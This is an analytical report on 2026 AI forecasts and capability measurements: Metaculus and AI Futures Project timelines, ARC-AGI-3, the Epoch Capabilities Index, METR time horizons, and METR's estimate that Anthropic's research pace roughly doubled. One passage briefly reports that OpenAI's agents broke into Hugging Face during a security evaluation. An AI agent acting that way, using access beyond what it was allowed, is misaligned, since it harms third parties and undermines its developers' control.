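Some published forecasts moved later, though Shumer's readers might have expected them all to move earlier. The table shows medians. The rows for Kokotajlo and Lifland come from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and, for Lifland's dates, from AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026).

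| Forecaster | Milestone | Earlier forecast | Later forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | Weakly general AI | April 2027 (as of August 2025) | August 2028 (as of July 2026) |
| Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Late 2029 (as of about January 2026) | Mid-2028 (as of April 2026) |
| Lifland | Automated coder | Early 2032 (as of about January 2026) | Mid-2030 (as of April 2026) |

The milestones are very different. An automated coder exists when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Metaculus defines weakly general AI as a single system that can pass a conversation test, a test of ambiguous pronouns and a school mathematics exam, and can also learn an old Atari game. Better coding agents bring an automated coder closer almost by definition, but they do little for weakly general AI, which also depends on somebody running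 all four tests on one system.

A forecaster can therefore expect one milestone earlier than others do and another later, without contradiction. In the comments on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster found from his numbers that he expected an automated coder slightly sooner than Lifland did, but AI that outperforms top experts across the board slightly later.

Part of the change in the Metaculus forecast is due to the passing of time. In August 2025 the forecast date was 20 months away, and in July 2026 it was 25 months away. If forecasters thought the milestone was equally likely to arrive in any month, their date would move one month later every month as long as it hadn't arrived. That would account for 11 of the 16 months. The other five are a modest increase in the expected wait. Kokotajlo's expected wait, by contrast, fell from almost four years to a little over two.

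The comparison also covers different periods. The Metaculus readings include both the pessimism of late 2025 and the recovery, while Kokotajlo's include only the recovery. According to Wiblin, Kokotajlo's group had lengthened its timelines by one to two years in late 2025, after correcting its model to account for AI research getting harder as the easy discoveries run out. In April 2026, a commenter noted that the group's dates lay between its original forecast and the longer one from the end of 2025. Kokotajlo's change of mind therefore looks much smaller when measured over the whole year.

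Not all of the change came from new models. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) lists AI Futures Project's switch to a revised version of METR's measurements as the first reason. Differing definitions probably explain much of the disagreement with Metaculus, but the choice of starting dates matters about as much. The group reported only slightly shorter timelines in its next update.

### The public, Mythos and the summer of 2026

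The first of these swings hardly showed in American opinion. The Pew Research Center found that 52% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI in August 2023, 51% in August 2024, just before o1, and 50% in June 2025, after o3 and *AI 2027*. Pew's question doesn't measure how fast people expect AI to improve, but a large rise in expectations might well have affected their concern too.

People who follow AI closely reacted strongly to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. When METR published its estimate for the model in May, some forecasters worried that the model had "broken" the tools for measuring progress (ClawdBytes, 2026). Marcus again replied that the graph showed 50% success on software tasks and did not address reliability. He was right about what the score means for practical work, but METR had used the same success rate for every earlier model,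 so that choice can't explain why the estimates had grown.

A different graph shocked Wiblin. It showed Mythos representing six months of progress in three, a discontinuity of three months. Over the next two months, Anthropic's progress seemed to return to its earlier pace. Wiblin suggested that Mythos had jumped ahead because it was much larger than previous models, perhaps five times as large. If so, similar jumps should follow every year or two, whenever a company trains a new largest model. He stressed that this rested on two data points. METR later found that Anthropic had progressed faster since October 2025, which makes a simple return to the old pace less likely.

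The clearest sign of wider alarm came in September, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, posted a warning that drew more than 100 million views within days. Fortune (2026) compares this with 6.1 million for a nearly identical post by Jan Leike when he left OpenAI in May 2024, and suggests that the political climate had changed more than the argument had. View counts are a poor measure of public opinion, though. Another Anthropic researcher's resignation warning got only about a million views in February 2026, the same month that Shumer's essay got more than 80 million.

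GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing on 3 September, may not be the only cause of the reaction. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation. People who became more worried that summer may have been responding to what AI could do, to its developers' failure to control it, or to both. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan told Fortune that opposition to AI also includes fear of unemployment, distrust of technology companies and anger at billionaires.

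Wiblin recorded his second review on 3 July, before the attack. By then he had already shortened his timeline by a year and moved closer to supporting a slowdown, though he had declined to sign the 2023 pause letter. The incidents therefore can't explain his change of mind, but the view counts don't separate their effect on the public from that of the new models.

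## 2024 to 2026: what the measurements show behind the releases

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing on 3 September 2026, set records on two measures, but the advance looks much larger on one than on the other. Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games on which the best AI score was 0.50% when the test came out in March. It scored 167 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), compared with 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025. Epoch AI puts the recent trend at 14 points a year. Extending that trend from GPT-5 gives about 165, so Astra was less than two months ahead of it.

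Astra did not stand out on another combined index either. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, gave it 53 points, six more than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and the same as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

### The leap on ARC-AGI-3

In ARC-AGI-3, an AI system plays unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. The score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people, who can solve all of the games.

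Part of the leap comes from the S-shaped curve that links ability to scores. A score of 0.50% is 5.3 units of ability below the curve's halfway point, and three successive gains of two units each would raise it to 3.6%, 21% and 67%. The last gain raises the score by far the most, although all three are equal in ability.

The scores of three OpenAI models fit this pattern closely. The first two come from OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), and the third from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

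| Model | Score | Gain in percentage points | Position on the curve | Gain in units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | | −5.5 | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 7.4 | −2.5 | 3.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 54.9 | 0.5 | 3.0 |

Astra's gain was seven times as large as Sol's in percentage points, but the two gains were the same size in units of ability. The comparison is only rough, because the score measures efficiency rather than the chance of a right answer.

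The ARC-AGI-3 score rose unusually fast even after correcting for the shape of the curve. It rose by almost six units in about half a year. In 2025, the best scores on OSWorld and Cybench, two of the benchmarks in AI Digest's forecasting survey, each rose by about two.

Some of the ability was probably there before anyone measured it. The result depends on the harness, the software that shows the model each game and passes on its moves. OpenAI found in July that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the model's oldest moves once the record grew too long. Sol therefore had to work out each game again at every turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the old moves, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

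OpenAI had an interest in blaming the test, but ARC Prize, which runs it, then found something similar. Astra's 62.7% comes from ARC Prize's standard harness, which gives every company's models the same simple interface and lets them keep only the notes they write. With a second harness that uses OpenAI's own memory features, Astra scored 98.6% at the same setting and 99.9% at its best. On the curve, the change from 62.7% to 98.6% is 3.7 units, more than the difference between Sol and Astra. Astra was still far ahead of Sol when both had better memory, but the comparison is loose because Sol played the public games and Astra played the hidden ones.

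ARC Prize called Astra a "step-function change" in what leading models can do, but did not claim it was AGI. It also observed that current models tend either to miss a game's rules or, once they understand them, to play about as efficiently as people. If many games become solvable at a similar level of ability, even an ordinary improvement could produce a leap in the average score. ARC-AGI-3 would then be very sensitive to differences in ability, but only within a narrow range. It is already nearly useless for comparing Astra with better models on the second harness.

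### What the combined index can hide

The smooth rise in the ECI would be weak evidence against leaps if the index smoothed them away. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method behind it. They apply to whole benchmarks the formula that Epoch AI uses for single questions:

score of model m on benchmark b = σ(α × (C − D))

Here C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how steeply the score rises with ability. The researchers used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Most models had scores on only some of the benchmarks, so the researchers estimated all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together, choosing the values that best fit the known scores. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared through other models that share benchmarks with each.

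The scores alone don't determine the scale, since adding ten to every ability and every difficulty, for example, would leave all the predicted scores unchanged. Ho and colleagues therefore set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to zero and its slope to one. This choice can shift or stretch the whole history, but it can't turn a jump into a straight line.

The method also ignores release dates, so it doesn't pull a model's score towards the scores of models released just before it. If most benchmark scores had leapt together, the index would have leapt too, as it did with the first reasoning models in September 2024.

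But the index obscures differences between kinds of ability. Suppose it combines 30 equally informative benchmarks, and a new model gains six units on one and half a unit on each of the others. Its estimated ability will rise by roughly the average gain, 0.68 units, compared with 0.5 if it had gained half a unit on every benchmark. A leap that transforms one kind of work would therefore be hard to distinguish in the index from a slightly better than usual release.

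A model that is too good for the tests causes a different problem. A model four units above a benchmark's difficulty should score 98%, and one eight units above should score 99.97%. Errors in the questions can easily hide that difference. The fitting procedure also slightly penalises extreme values, which lowers the estimate for such a model. Until researchers add harder benchmarks, the index could record a huge advance as a modest one.

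Each score is also uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% interval for o1-mini, one of the first two reasoning models, runs from 133 to 138. At 14 points a year, that range covers more than four months of progress, so one model's score can hardly show a jump of a month or two. *The Decoder* reports that the lead on the index had changed hands 17 times since early 2024, that the typical leader lasted about seven weeks, and that the jumps between leaders have become faster but smaller. When several companies release models this often, the overall record can be fairly smooth even if each company's progress is uneven.

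The ECI is therefore good evidence that no release between GPT-5 and Astra brought a broad advance of a year or more, at least on work its benchmarks cover, but much weaker evidence that no particular ability leapt.

The latest score is further from the trend. In November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, above the trend from before Astra. Growth of 14 points a year from GPT-5 would have given about 168 by then, so the model was at least five months ahead. One model is not enough to establish a new pace, and Epoch AI had also revised its method. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, says the new version estimates uncertainty on a sounder basis. However, its scores may not be exactly comparable with earlier ones.

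### The acceleration of 2024

The ECI shows a clearer acceleration in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, which is roughly 90% faster. Ho and colleagues fitted a line with one bend to the record scores and found almost the same increase. On their original scale, the slope rose by a factor of 1.95, from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year.

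They also tested how often this procedure finds an acceleration that isn't there. They generated artificial scores in which progress never sped up, fitted the bent line, and counted a false alarm whenever the slope at least doubled. This happened 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on how noisy the data were and how long the record was. Even if the procedure caught every real doubling, an alarm would multiply the odds that one had occurred by only about 2.6 (1 ÷ 0.38). In 2024 the slope slightly less than doubled, so it did not raise an alarm.

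Epoch AI's later comparison of eight curves is better evidence because it tested the curves' predictions. A curve with a jump and a faster trend did best on three of the four measures. But Epoch AI notes that several other accelerating curves also did well on each measure, so it could not determine a precise growth rate.

The estimated date of the bend, April 2024, is compatible with the most popular explanation, reasoning models, even though OpenAI released the first ones five months later, in September. Suppose that progress ran at 6 points a year, jumped 6.6 points in September 2024, then continued at 14 points a year. If the second line is extended backwards, the gap between the two lines shrinks by 8 points a year, so they meet about ten months before the jump, in late 2023. A fitted line that can bend but not jump would therefore bend before the actual change.

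It's harder to say which changes in these models mattered. Developers increased their use of reinforcement learning, had models write out intermediate reasoning, and gave them more computation for each answer at around the same time. Public benchmark results can't easily separate their effects.

GPT-4's long lead could also explain the acceleration. It topped the index for about a year, until early 2024. If it was unusually far ahead when it came out, rivals spent much of that year catching up and the best score stood still just before the acceleration, which would make later progress look fast by comparison. More companies were competing by the time progress sped up, which gave the record more chances to rise. Epoch AI also warns that ECI estimates from before 2023 are highly uncertain, so the earliest part of the trend is weak.

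The acceleration may also be uneven across capabilities. Epoch AI found it on three measures that consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and therefore train on them. Progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up nearly as much.

Whatever caused it, the new pace lasted about two years. Noticing it early would have helped a forecaster a lot, though less than one might expect over a single year. Ho and colleagues extended the trend from the start of September 2024, an especially bad time to do so because the first reasoning models were about to appear. A year later, their forecast was only slightly too low.

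### Time horizons

A model's time horizon is METR's estimate of how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to the website Globaia, the longest horizon grew from 2 seconds in 2019 to about 17 hours in April 2026. That is about fifteen doublings in seven years, or one every six months on average.

The horizon also grew faster from 2024. Ho and colleagues cite METR's original study, which found that the doubling time may have shortened from seven months to four, an acceleration of about 75%. Epoch AI estimates an acceleration of 40%, starting in October 2024. The size of the estimated acceleration therefore depends on the method.

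These two records are closely related. Ho and colleagues found that

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × C − 4.58)

where C is ability on their scale. Differences in C explain 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. A steady rise of 0.55 units a year, their estimate for the whole period, multiplies the horizon by 7.6 each year, which means it doubles about every four months. Exponential growth in horizons and straight-line growth in the ECI are therefore largely two descriptions of the same progress. Their agreement is reassuring, but it is not independent confirmation, since both rely heavily on tasks with answers that a computer can check.

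METR considers estimates of time horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The problem remained in November, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were becoming harder to measure. Researchers might therefore miss a leap beyond the longest tasks, or mistake a few lucky successes on those tasks for one.

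One alternative is perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, or roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between. thezvi's *AI #197* reports that OpenAI has published this figure for its basic text-predicting models over time and suggested it as a measure of progress. Unlike an exam, perplexity has no ceiling, but it leaves out later training with reinforcement learning, which seems to have produced much of the recent improvement.

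The 50% success rate also matters when people apply horizons to real work. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, cite an analysis by Toby Ord, who found that METR's data fit a model in which an AI system has a constant chance of failing at every moment of a task. Then

chance of success = 0.5^(length of task ÷ time horizon)

A system with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 5 hours and 99% of the time on tasks of about 14 minutes. Margondai and colleagues put the 80% horizon slightly lower, at about a quarter of the 50% horizon.

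OpenAI's records of its own research work suggest that the 50% and 80% horizons, the task lengths at which agents succeed 50% and 80% of the time, can grow at different speeds. From March to October 2026, the success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If the success rate in each month follows an S-shaped curve as tasks get longer, these figures imply that the 50% horizon grew from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours, doubling every five months, which is close to METR's pace. The 80% horizon would have grown only from about 13 minutes to 16.

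This extrapolation is rough, especially at 80%, because it goes far beyond the data. Still, it fits Naam's finding that OpenAI's real 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR-based forecasts predicted. Agents may quickly learn to complete longer tasks occasionally while remaining unreliable on short ones. Someone who needs a task done correctly almost every time would then see much slower progress than METR's chart suggests.

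### Is AI speeding up its own development?

Past leaps would be a poor guide to future ones if AI had begun to do a large part of AI research. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, calls this the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains and possible discontinuities.

To forecast an acceleration, one has to know how fast research is getting harder as well as how much AI helps. Suppose a 14-point rise in the ECI takes 12 months, and each such rise makes research 20% faster. If each rise takes the same amount of research, the next three will take 10 months, 8.3 months and 6.9 months, so all four will take just over three years instead of four. But if each rise takes 30% more research than the last, the next two will take 13 months and 14.1 months, and progress will slow down even though AI keeps making researchers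 more productive.

The most detailed evidence comes from METR's study of Anthropic, described in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models.

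METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. METR's main measurement came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to hugobowne's notes, *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, this version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. It detects acceleration by fitting a line with one bend and comparing the slopes on either side. Ho and colleagues' false alarms came from a similar procedure. Anthropic has more data than they assumed, but its version could still produce the same kind of error.

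METR's estimate of 1.9 times the earlier rate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable analyses, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included models from every developer. According to Bot Mutiny, METR says the figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others are. The lower figure also fits nostalgebraist's suspicion that Anthropic was going through an acceleration that OpenAI had gone through a year earlier.

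Anthropic's own statements had been more cautious. In August it said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put the figure just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In September, Anthropic reported no sustained doubling of its pace in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a document about the model's abilities and risks. thezvi says Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the same document.

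These findings are closer than the headlines suggest, because an estimate of 1.5 to 2 is compatible with both "no sustained doubling" and "about twice as fast". METR's estimate was higher than the 1.7 in Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 mainly because METR had newer, unreleased models to examine. The disagreement matters mostly because a factor of two was a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

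METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration in progress, with substantial uncertainty. By that estimate, if the pace has doubled, it would have risen to about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help. METR is confident that training computation did not start growing faster, which rules out the most obvious alternative explanation. However, it thinks other factors probably contributed to the start of the acceleration in late 2025.

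Ho and colleagues estimated that better methods contributed about 0.3 of the 0.55 units that leading models gained each year, and that more computation contributed the rest. If computation kept contributing the same amount, methods would have to improve about 2.7 times as fast to raise the total yearly gain by a factor of 1.9. The contribution from methods could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5 units, so research could have had to speed up by a factor of anywhere from two to six. This is a large change to attribute to AI in one year, but it's far below what Anthropic's employees report.

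People using Anthropic's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express. That was double the figure they had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Even if both answers were accurate, the company would speed up much less. Suppose AI speeds up 55% of the work and the rest, such as waiting for a training run to finish, takes as long as before. Doing that 55% six times as fast would make the work as a whole 1.8 times as fast, and doing it 12 times as fast would make the whole only about twice as fast.

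The answers may well be too high. In an earlier review, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's survey of its staff provided little evidence about overall risk. The sample was small, the wording could have influenced the answers, and METR had found in its own research that people struggle to judge such effects accurately.

OpenAI asked its researchers more concretely what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of the people on their team. If output were proportional to team size, this would mean the agents made a team about 1.7 times as productive. These answers are still opinions, but choosing between two resources is probably easier than imagining one's work without AI.

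Humans also remain essential to the research. OpenAI's agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but on only 35% of those that involved launching them and 25% of those that involved writing certain kinds of code for running models. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agrees with many of METR's conclusions and says AI is speeding up the company's research, though it is hard to tell by how much. He also notes METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training models by itself.

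AI probably already contributes to faster progress, at least at Anthropic and on tasks whose results are easy to check. The measurements are not yet evidence of a feedback loop, in which each improvement shortens the wait for the next, because a one-time doubling of research speed would produce the same results. To distinguish the two, METR would have to find that the pace had risen again after the first increase, or that research was not getting harder fast enough to cancel the help from AI. METR saw no significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress, but outsiders can't check this because Anthropic redacted the analysis.
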